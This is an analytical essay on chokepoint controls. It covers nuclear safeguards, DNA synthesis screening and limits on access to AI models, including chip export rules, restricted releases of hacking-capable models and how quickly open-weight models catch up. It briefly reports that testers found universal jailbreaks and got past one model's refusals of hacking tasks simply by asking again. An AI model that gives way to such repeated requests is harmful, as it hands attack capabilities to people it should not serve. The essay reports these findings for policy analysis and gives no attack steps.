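Uranium is fairly common, but only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Weapons usually contain uranium enriched to around 90 per cent, and because the isotopes are chemically almost identical, separating them takes an industrial plant. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and extracting it means processing intensely radioactive fuel. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak, most of them building and running the plants that made the fissile material.

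Modern plants are smaller but still difficult to hide. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that enriching uranium and extracting plutonium either take large installations or give off emissions that monitors can detect. A team can assemble the weapon in a small laboratory, so inspectors concentrate on the fissile material, which governments and a few licensed companies supply. The Foresight Institute adds that ordinary people have no need to trade uranium privately or do anything that resembles a nuclear test.

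The main weakness of fissile material as a chokepoint is that it has civilian uses. Power-station fuel usually contains less than 5 per cent uranium-235 and can't make a bomb, but the centrifuges that produce it can also enrich it to weapons grade. A state can therefore build most of what it needs for a weapon under cover of a civilian programme and put off deciding whether to make one, a strategy that Allison and Herzog call hedging. No substitute for fissile material has appeared in eighty years. Allison and Herzog mention that AI might help existing nuclear powers develop pure-fusion weapons, which would not need a uranium or plutonium trigger, but there is no evidence that anyone has built one.

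### How inspectors account for it

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear sites. The inspectors work much like auditors. For each site and period, they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

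If a store starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 30 kg, it should hold 120 kg. If inspectors measure only 112 kg, 8 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that could make one bomb. The agency aims to detect the loss of that much ready-to-use material within about a month, because a state could turn it into a weapon within weeks.

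Measurements are never exact, and at large plants even small errors matter a lot. If a plant extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The accounts alone then can't show whether enough for a bomb is missing, so the IAEA also relies on cameras, seals, operating records and visits.

Accounting covers only the material that inspectors know about. In 1991, after the Gulf War, they discovered an extensive secret weapons programme in Iraq, where the IAEA had been inspecting declared sites for years. The agency's members responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that agree to it. Governments also pass on what they learn from satellites and intercepted communications. Allison and Herzog point out that detection has tended to improve in bursts after a crisis.

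### The record of nuclear control

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that a US president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. Today nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six weapons and dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

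Kennedy had reason to stress the danger because he wanted a treaty to ban nuclear tests. The gap between the 25 nuclear powers he warned of and today's nine may partly reflect his overestimate of how many governments wanted a bomb. But his warning wasn't absurd, since around thirty countries, including Sweden and Switzerland, have at some time explored building nuclear weapons. Since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, only India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built their first weapons, and only North Korea had joined the treaty before doing so.

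Inspectors have missed several programmes besides Iraq's. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through a network of private suppliers. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that the IAEA had never visited and later judged very likely to have been a nuclear reactor.

In 1992, inspectors' samples suggested that North Korea had extracted more plutonium than it admitted. It tested its first bomb in 2006. Inspections had given governments 14 years of warning, but control still failed because none of them found a response it was willing to risk. Iran shows how much inspectors depend on access. When Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. For months afterwards, the IAEA couldn't verify where that uranium was.

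No private group is known to have had a nuclear weapon. Even Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy group, got nowhere with its interest in Australian uranium. This record is more impressive given how much material has to be guarded. The world has roughly 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and more than 500 tonnes of separated plutonium. Together they amount to over 100,000 significant quantities, so losing even a hundred-thousandth of the total could mean losing enough for a bomb. Most of the material belongs to the military forces of nuclear-armed states, which guard it themselves and don't open it to the IAEA. Some has leaked, including 2.7 kg of highly enriched uranium that Czech police found in a parked car in Prague in December 1994. We also don't know how many groups have seriously tried to get enough for a bomb, so the absence of a terrorist bomb is only limited evidence that the material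 is well guarded.

### How much of this is due to control

Japan has more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, about a thousand times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb, and its engineers could surely design a weapon. A lack of material can't explain why Japan has no nuclear weapons. The United States has promised to protect it, and many Japanese people have opposed nuclear weapons since Hiroshima. West Germany was equally capable and had a similar promise.

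In the 1970s South Korea began a secret weapons programme after the United States withdrew some of its troops. The United States threatened to reconsider the alliance and its financing of South Korean reactors, and opposed the sale of a French plant that would have extracted plutonium. South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. The United States had both restricted the material and given the government strong reasons not to seek it.

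Allison and Herzog cite the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro for the view that a state needs both the willingness and the opportunity to build a bomb. If so, there is no single correct way to divide the credit for prevention between security guarantees, which reduce willingness, and controls, which reduce opportunity. In a hypothetical case, 40 states would build weapons if nobody tried to prevent it. The guarantees persuade half of them not to, and controls stop half of the rest, leaving ten. Counting the guarantees first credits them with preventing 20 programmes and the controls with preventing ten. Counting the controls first reverses the figures. Guarantees and controls also help each other. For example, a government that trusts inspectors to find a neighbour's secret programme has less reason to start its own.

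Security guarantees and pressure probably explain most of the nuclear restraint of rich American allies. Controls on material probably matter more for poorer or more isolated states, such as Libya, which spent years buying equipment and never got close to a weapon. They matter most for private groups, which nobody offers a security guarantee. So the nuclear record is mixed evidence about what chokepoint controls can do against a capable state, but fairly good evidence about their effect on small groups.

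### Whether detection will keep its lead

Allison and Herzog worry that AI could help states both to make material and to hide it. They express the balance at time *t* as

*RAI*(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*)

where *P* is a state's ability to escape detection, *D* is the ability of others to detect it, and *RAI* is the "relative advantage index". They start with *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, so the index is −30 and detection is well ahead. They then let *P* grow smoothly, slowly levelling off, because companies improve general-purpose AI for commercial reasons, while *D* rises in steps as governments react to crises. Take a simpler version with invented rates. If *P* rises by 10 points a year and *D* by 15 points every five years, *P* catches up in three years. Detection remains behind even after its first improvement.

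The starting values are judgements, and Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to organise the problem, not a forecast. They also cite Montgomery's opposing argument that states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they did with earlier ones. Advice from an AI model doesn't remove the need for an industrial plant, so the nuclear chokepoint seems likely to last longer than one that depends mainly on expertise. Better 3D printers might weaken it more than AI advice would, because they could make parts that suppliers now refuse to export.

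### How DNA suppliers screen orders

In 2002 scientists reported making poliovirus from chemicals. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American screening back to that experiment and notes that private organisations took the first steps. In 2009 leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

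Before making anything, a DNA supplier that screens orders compares each one with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks whether the customer is suspicious, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. It then fills the order, delays it to ask more questions, or refuses it.

The customer check is necessary because nearly all orders are harmless, including most of those that software flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that suppliers receive a million orders a year, of which ten are malicious, and that software flags 95 per cent of the malicious orders and 1 per cent of the others. It will flag about 10,000 orders, of which only nine or ten are malicious, so somebody has to find out who placed each one and why. At an hour per order, the checks would occupy about six people full-time, which an industry can afford. If the software flagged 10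 per cent of harmless orders, they would occupy about sixty, and researchers would wait longer for ordinary supplies.

Synthetic DNA is a mixed case by the five tests. The chemicals are easy to buy, but the ability to turn them into long, accurate sequences is scarce. One advantage over uranium ore is that a DNA order specifies exactly what the customer wants. DNA has an enormous number of innocent uses, but hardly anyone needs the genes of smallpox. The control can therefore be much narrower than a restriction on all synthetic DNA, as long as suppliers can recognise the dangerous sequences.

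### What tests of screening have found

In October 2025 *Science* published a Microsoft-led study that tested whether screening software could recognise harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. The researchers designed more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins and ran them through four screening tools. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that some of the redesigned sequences escaped detection, and that screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared. With the fixes, the tools detected on average about 97 per cent of the designs that the researchers thought most likely to work. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

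A 3 per cent leak rate would be excellent for controls on smuggling. If three attackers each submitted one such design, there would be about a 9 per cent chance of at least one getting through, although that attacker would still have all the laboratory work to do. The researchers' handling of the flaw is also encouraging. They found it as outsiders and told the people who could fix it before publishing. This improved the central control, and it is close to what Brin means by reciprocal accountability.

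Actual suppliers did much worse when researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, sent disguised orders to 38 companies. According to results reported in 2024, 36 of them shipped material that thorough screening should have stopped. The orders were deliberately hard to detect, so the 95 per cent failure rate can't be assumed for suspicious orders in general. But the test shows that good software is not enough if companies don't use it or don't investigate what it flags.

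Researchers at Ben-Gurion University have since developed another screening algorithm that caught every disguised toxin sequence in their own test data without a false alarm, according to Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp*, a Vietnamese news report. This result is promising, but real orders are more varied, and even a very low false-alarm rate would flag many harmless orders in a million.

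### Where the DNA chokepoint is weakening

Screening works best when laboratories have to order DNA from an outside supplier. Benchtop synthesisers let laboratories make DNA themselves, so the sequences go unscreened unless the machine checks them. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, that as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

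Screening is also uneven. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA suppliers at about 34 per cent and warns that one poorly regulated supplier can undermine the screening done by all the others. This is the weakest-link problem again. A careful company also has to pay for software and staff, while a competitor that skips the checks can charge less and deliver sooner.

By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If the 90 per cent applies to the companies that screen, a malicious buyer who picked a supplier at random would fail about 72 per cent of the time. That would be a large improvement, but well short of the 97 per cent that an authority would need to stop if 100,000 people were able to cause a catastrophe. Screening would have to work with other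 obstacles, such as the difficulty of the laboratory work. Monrad and colleagues accept that screening may become less robust than they once hoped, and say they would give it lower priority if that happened.

A list of known dangers also needs revising more often than it used to. In August 2026 *Science* published work in which AI designed the genomes of 16 functioning viruses that infect only bacteria. If designers can make sequences that differ more from anything in nature, suppliers will learn less from comparing orders with known pathogens. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues that future systems will have to judge what a sequence would do as well as what it resembles.

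### The law in December 2026

A US framework issued in April 2024 required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed its screening rules. Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* points out that the framework did not bind suppliers or customers outside that research. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a US health department page, President Trump ordered agencies in May 2025 to revise or replace it.

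The White House issued the replacement, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. According to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy takes full effect in October 2027. Federally funded researchers will then have to buy DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers, which must screen orders with approved software, verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test the suppliers by posing as an attacker.

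An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, even if only one researcher was at fault. The government is using an incentive to enforce prevention. The threat should work on universities, which have a lot to lose, but it doesn't cover private buyers with no federal grant.

The policy has other limits. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about benchtop machines already in use, since the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back but doesn't require it. She also notes that people can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch. A later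 president could revise the policy without asking Congress.

A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would go further by directing the Commerce Department to make all gene synthesis providers screen their orders and customers (The National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). The bill's findings describe screening as a stopgap while the government develops something more comprehensive (US Senate, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*). A House bill followed on 31 August and went to committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). In mid-November, the Nuclear Threat Initiative was urging sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

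Many of the companies that would have to comply support such a law. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening in June 2026, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The law would cost the AI companies almost nothing. The manufacturers have a commercial reason to support it as well as a public-spirited one, because it would impose the same costs on competitors that don't screen.

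In the European Union, screening rules are still a proposal. The European Commission's Biotech Act, published in December 2025, would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and for benchtop equipment, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The Commission cites differing or missing national rules as a reason to act. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still listed the regulation as a legislative proposal in April. In mid-2026 ministers agreed a position on a companion directive, but that directive deals with genetically modified microorganisms and the processing of organs, according to ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive*. EU laws of this size often take well over a year to negotiate, so screening is unlikely to become compulsory across the EU before 2027.

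Screening of synthetic DNA is voluntary in Britain, under guidance that the government published in October 2024. The guidance, *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, also describes some binding laws that apply later in the process. Laboratories need permission from the Health and Safety Executive for work involving genetic modification, and the rules treat a full-length copy of a viral genome as a microorganism if it could be infectious by itself. In August 2026 ministers were considering whether to amend existing laws to require screening, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

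Britain, the United States and the European Commission have chosen or proposed three different methods of getting DNA suppliers to screen orders: voluntary guidance, conditions attached to public money, and a compulsory rule for everyone. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares all three for Europe. Only a compulsory rule reaches a supplier that doesn't want to screen and has no publicly funded customers. Even a compulsory rule doesn't apply abroad, although Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that the United States could spread screening to other countries by making it a condition of selling to American customers. That might well influence a large Chinese exporter, but not a Chinese supplier that sells only at home.

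### Why biological control has to look inside laboratories

| Test | Fissile material | Synthetic DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Uranium ore is common, bomb material is rare | Chemicals are common, long accurate sequences are harder to make |
| Few suppliers | Mostly governments and licensed companies | Many companies in many countries, plus benchtop machines |
| Visible signature | Large plants and detectable emissions | Clear in an order, faint inside a laboratory |
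| Little innocent use | Almost none for private individuals | Enormous overall, very little for the most dangerous sequences |
| Slow substitution | No substitute in eighty years | Other methods already exist |

The IAEA oversees roughly 1,300 facilities and other locations, which most people will never enter. People can use nuclear electricity for decades without inspectors learning anything about them. The Foresight Institute contrasts this with biology, where monitors need to recognise activity at the scale of molecules, in small laboratories with general-purpose equipment. The same machine might print part of a vaccine or something dangerous, and an observer outside the building would notice no difference.

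The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no system for verifying compliance. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that visits would not reliably catch cheats and would expose drug companies' secrets. Imperfect inspections might still have deterred some cheating, but the Soviet Union's record supports the American claim that cheats would be hard to catch. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Outside scientists established the real cause only in the 1990s, when they mapped where the victims had been and found that the locations lay in a line downwind of the plant.

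DNA screening avoids some of this intrusion by checking orders instead of monitoring laboratories. The American rule for benchtop machines brings the check back into the laboratory, because researchers will need authorisation for each new job on their own equipment. This is a burden if the system goes offline during an experiment or wrongly refuses a harmless sequence, and companies will want to know who can read their designs. It is still far less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera, and with a short list of dangerous sequences it will rarely affect honest researchers. If AI makes it necessary for the software to judge what unfamiliar sequences might do, it will flag many more experiments that have nothing to do with weapons.

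## Control of access to AI capabilities

A DNA company can block access by refusing an order, because the customer needs the company to make the molecules. An AI model is a file, so anyone who obtains it can copy it for almost nothing and no longer needs the developer. Access controls on AI therefore have to work before the file exists or while its owner keeps it private.

### Five places to limit access

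The file contains the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. A developer produces them by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Most people then use the model over the internet, and it runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Companies or governments can limit access at five points in this process.

| Point of control | Who controls it | What they can do | What remains after the weights are public |
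|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | A few manufacturers, and governments that license exports | Keep most people from training a leading model | Users still need chips to run the model, but far fewer |
| Training | The developer, and any government able to inspect or license large projects | Stop a dangerous model from existing | A say over later models only |
| Weights | The developer, which guards the file | Keep the model in one place | Nothing |
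| Hosted access | The developer or a cloud company | Check who customers are, watch for misuse and ban people | Nothing, because users can run their own copies |
| Refusals | The developer, which trains the model to decline some requests | Stop casual misuse | Very little, because users can retrain the model |

Chips come closest to fissile material on the five tests of a good chokepoint. Nvidia designs most of the chips developers use for training, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest circuits. The largest data centres are also hard to hide. But many ordinary businesses want the same chips, and Barnett and Scher (2025) warn in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that training a leading model might not always take many thousands of them.

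Refusals are the weakest of the five. When the non-profit Far.ai tested two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI, it discovered universal jailbreaks by the hundred, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A universal jailbreak gets past a model's refusals on almost any subject. The two companies can at least repair a model that runs on their own computers, but nobody can repair a copy that runs on someone else's.

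In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, points out that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, improve the safeguards, choose the users or withdraw the model. When AISI tested V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

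### Releases that companies restricted in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model finds software flaws and writes programs that exploit them, with little human help. Mosk (2026) reports in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that it was the first model in AISI's tests to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, with nobody defending the network.

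Anthropic said it would not make the model generally available. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to 12 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, to look for flaws in their own and open-source software. It also admitted more than 40 organisations that it didn't name, and in June about 150 more in over 15 countries. Chinese and Russian companies could not take part because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models. Independent researchers who are paid for finding flaws in other companies' software did not get the model either.

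In September OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra in its highest category of cyber risk and said only a small group of testers would have its full hacking capabilities. The version for other customers refuses advanced hacking requests. On 5 November OpenAI released a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, its programme for people who test defences by attacking them. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, users must meet extra identity and account security requirements, and the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request is risky. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak's tier for defenders put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

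The Chinese company Z.ai instead delayed the release of its new model's weights. In August it said that the model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold them back for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks is enough to warn people or fix a few urgent problems, but once users have the weights, they can remove the controls from the model.

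In each case, the company chose its own customers and can change its mind, but it can't stop a competitor from publishing an equally capable model. Mosk notes that Anthropic's terms resemble an export control because they allocate a strategic technology along geopolitical lines, although no government wrote them.

### What governments can require

The main public control is on chips. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and it has changed the rules several times. In December 2025, for example, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

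People disagree about what these controls are for, which makes it hard to judge whether they work. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that there has been very little clarity or agreement about the goal. The companies that want to sell chips to the United Arab Emirates argue that China would otherwise do so. Wiblin objected that China can't make such chips, and Toner agreed.

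Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) argues that export controls might limit how many countries or companies can build the most advanced models, because that can take hundreds of thousands of chips, but they cannot stop somebody from running a published model on eight chips in a basement. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, similarly argues that as models spread, protecting systems against misuse becomes the main problem and denying adversaries chips matters less.

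Governments have done less to control access to finished models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

The European Commission has had a more direct power since 2 August 2026, when it became able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information from a developer, test the model and ask for changes. If necessary, it can restrict the model's sale in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers should work for a hosted model, because the company can switch it off for European customers. With an open-weight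 model, the Commission can penalise the developer but can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. A foreign developer with no business in Europe may not care about the fine.

### How long the restrictions last

A company that restricts a model controls who has its capabilities only until others can reproduce them, and open-weight models follow within months. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI measured the delay with an index that combines results from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. They had previously found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

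The delay grows to six months if the open-weight model has to score higher than the earlier model, instead of coming within the margin of error. Edwards and Emberson think they may have underestimated the gap, because companies don't always release their best models and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a delay of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

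AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed to between four and seven months, from six to ten for most of 2025. It tested two leading Chinese models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched models from four months earlier on the short tasks, but on the longest simulated attack it got only about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also put GLM-5.2 four months behind in hacking ability, and six months behind in overall ability.

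The most relevant comparison for Glasswing is with Mythos Preview itself. AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos's large jump. By October, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, thought that one of them, GLM-5.3, had reached Mythos Preview's level (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). If he is right, and Z.ai published the weights when its two weeks were up, Anthropic's restriction kept that capability out of general circulation for less than five months. Lambert says he isn't a cybersecurity expert, so his judgement is weaker evidence than the government tests.

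| Evidence | Open-weight model | Comparable earlier model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | Best available each day | Best of any kind | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
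| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Lambert's judgement | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | Under 5 months |

The evaluation company Vals found a similarly small gap in more recent tests. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian account of a Wired story, reports that in two simulated break-ins, OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak achieved about 81 per cent of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73 per cent. In the harder break-in, where the models had to get from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's achieved 21.

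These figures do not show how long a restriction on biological capabilities would last. AISI explicitly warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking tests. A model's general ability is probably some guide to its ability in biology, but that also depends on having the right training data, and nobody has published a comparable measurement for biology.

Capabilities can spread through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of two American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Nobody has proved it, and the model's developer, Z.ai, did not respond to Axios. If it is true, selling access to a closed model can help competitors copy it even if its weights stay secret.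 Limiting access to a few known customers would then also slow the copying.

### A fixed capability gets cheaper

The best models take more and more computing power to train, but matching an older model takes less and less. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10²⁴, about a sixth as many, to train V3, released 21 months later with open weights. V3 scored 133 on Epoch's index, higher than GPT-4's 126.

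If the number of operations needed for a given capability falls at that rate, by a factor of 6.4 in 21 months or about 2.9 a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years and 10²⁴ in a little over four. The rate is a rough estimate from only two models, and it probably understates the fall because one model was better than the other.

The computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls by almost two-thirds a year, which creates a problem for any law that uses computing power to decide which models are dangerous. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 is above that line and DeepSeek-V3 is below it, although V3 is more capable. The Commission can designate a model on other grounds, but it then has to assess the model instead of just counting operations.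 To keep covering the same capability, the threshold would have to fall at the same rate as the computing power needed, and the authority would have to oversee more and more developers.

Running a model can get cheaper too. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. These costs aren't directly comparable because V4-Pro did not get as far. But on short tasks that V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus cost $12.50. In the Vals tests, an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model. A criminal with a slightly worse model could therefore afford at least five times as many attempts.

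### What defenders can do in six months

Glasswing gives some evidence of what defenders can do with early access. Mosk compared the public record of software flaws at 13 organisations with access (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with the record at Chinese technology firms, which had no access. Each organisation with access disclosed about 36 more flaws a month, more than doubling its usual number, and took no longer to fix them. Independent researchers, who now had to compete with Mythos, kept working but moved to other companies' software.

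Anthropic chose organisations that were already good at security, and the size of the increase depends heavily on which firms they are compared with. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40 per cent, according to a summary of Mosk's paper that Mediafax reproduces.

The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell from 1.4 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. Most of this fall reflects the larger number of disclosures. If disclosures rise by 120 per cent and attackers exploit the same number of flaws as before, the share drops to about 0.6 per cent even though no attacks have been prevented. Mosk found that the number of exploited flaws stayed the same. Disclosing so many flaws therefore doesn't seem to have helped attackers, which had been a worry, but there is no sign yet of fewer attacks.

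Now suppose a software company's products contain 400 serious flaws that a new model can find. The company gets the model some months before attackers do and finds 65 flaws a month, roughly the rate at the organisations Mosk studied. Each patch takes a month to write. Customers then have to install the patches. A well-run bank installs 80 per cent of its outstanding patches every month, and an understaffed hospital installs 20 per cent.

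| Head start for defenders | Flaws still open at the bank | Flaws still open at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 400 |
| 4 months | 286 | 364 |
| 6 months | 156 | 294 |
| 12 months | 0 | 83 |

In six months, the bank closes about three-fifths of its flaws but the hospital only about a quarter. Both are still vulnerable if any one flaw is enough to get in, but attackers often have to combine several. If an attack needs three particular flaws, each equally likely to be open, about 6 per cent of the possible attacks still work against the bank and 40 per cent against the hospital.

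After six months, the hospital would have 164 flaws open if the company found all 400 in the first month, and 156 if the company worked no faster but the hospital installed patches as quickly as the bank. Access to a better model can help the company find flaws sooner. Installing patches faster takes technicians, money and perhaps new equipment, which an AI company's access programme doesn't provide. Mosk's data can't show how much of this happened, because they record when companies issued patches, not when customers installed them.

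### Whether to block access or prepare for it

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued for keeping dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists indefinitely. As Toner summarises their plan, governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard the weights of models that people could misuse, and technical safeguards would stop the models from helping with attacks. The argument for this plan has the same form as Bostrom's case for preventive policing, with AI as the technology that makes mass killing easier.

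Barnett and Scher's argument is strongest where defence can't catch up. Nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities the way a software company can patch a flaw in a month. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with human extinction, are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. If they are right, delaying general access only postpones the disaster.

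The short lag of open-weight models is some evidence that such a policy would fail, but not proof, because Z.ai and DeepSeek were free to publish. The lag measures how quickly companies release capable models when it is legal, and an agreement between the United States and China to forbid release might lengthen it a good deal. But the two countries would have to keep enforcing the ban as falling costs let more people reproduce the capability. Barnett and Scher would rather build the means to halt the most advanced development everywhere. Models that are never built can't be leaked, and the largest projects are the easiest to find. But a halt would have a much larger downside, because it would also prevent the beneficial uses of those models.

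Toner accepts that the danger is real but thinks indefinite non-proliferation would be invasive and ineffective. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She would use the months between a capability's first appearance and its general availability as an "adaptation buffer" in which to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar case for reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. Toner supports modest restrictions that lengthen the buffer, such as keeping the newest models private for a while.

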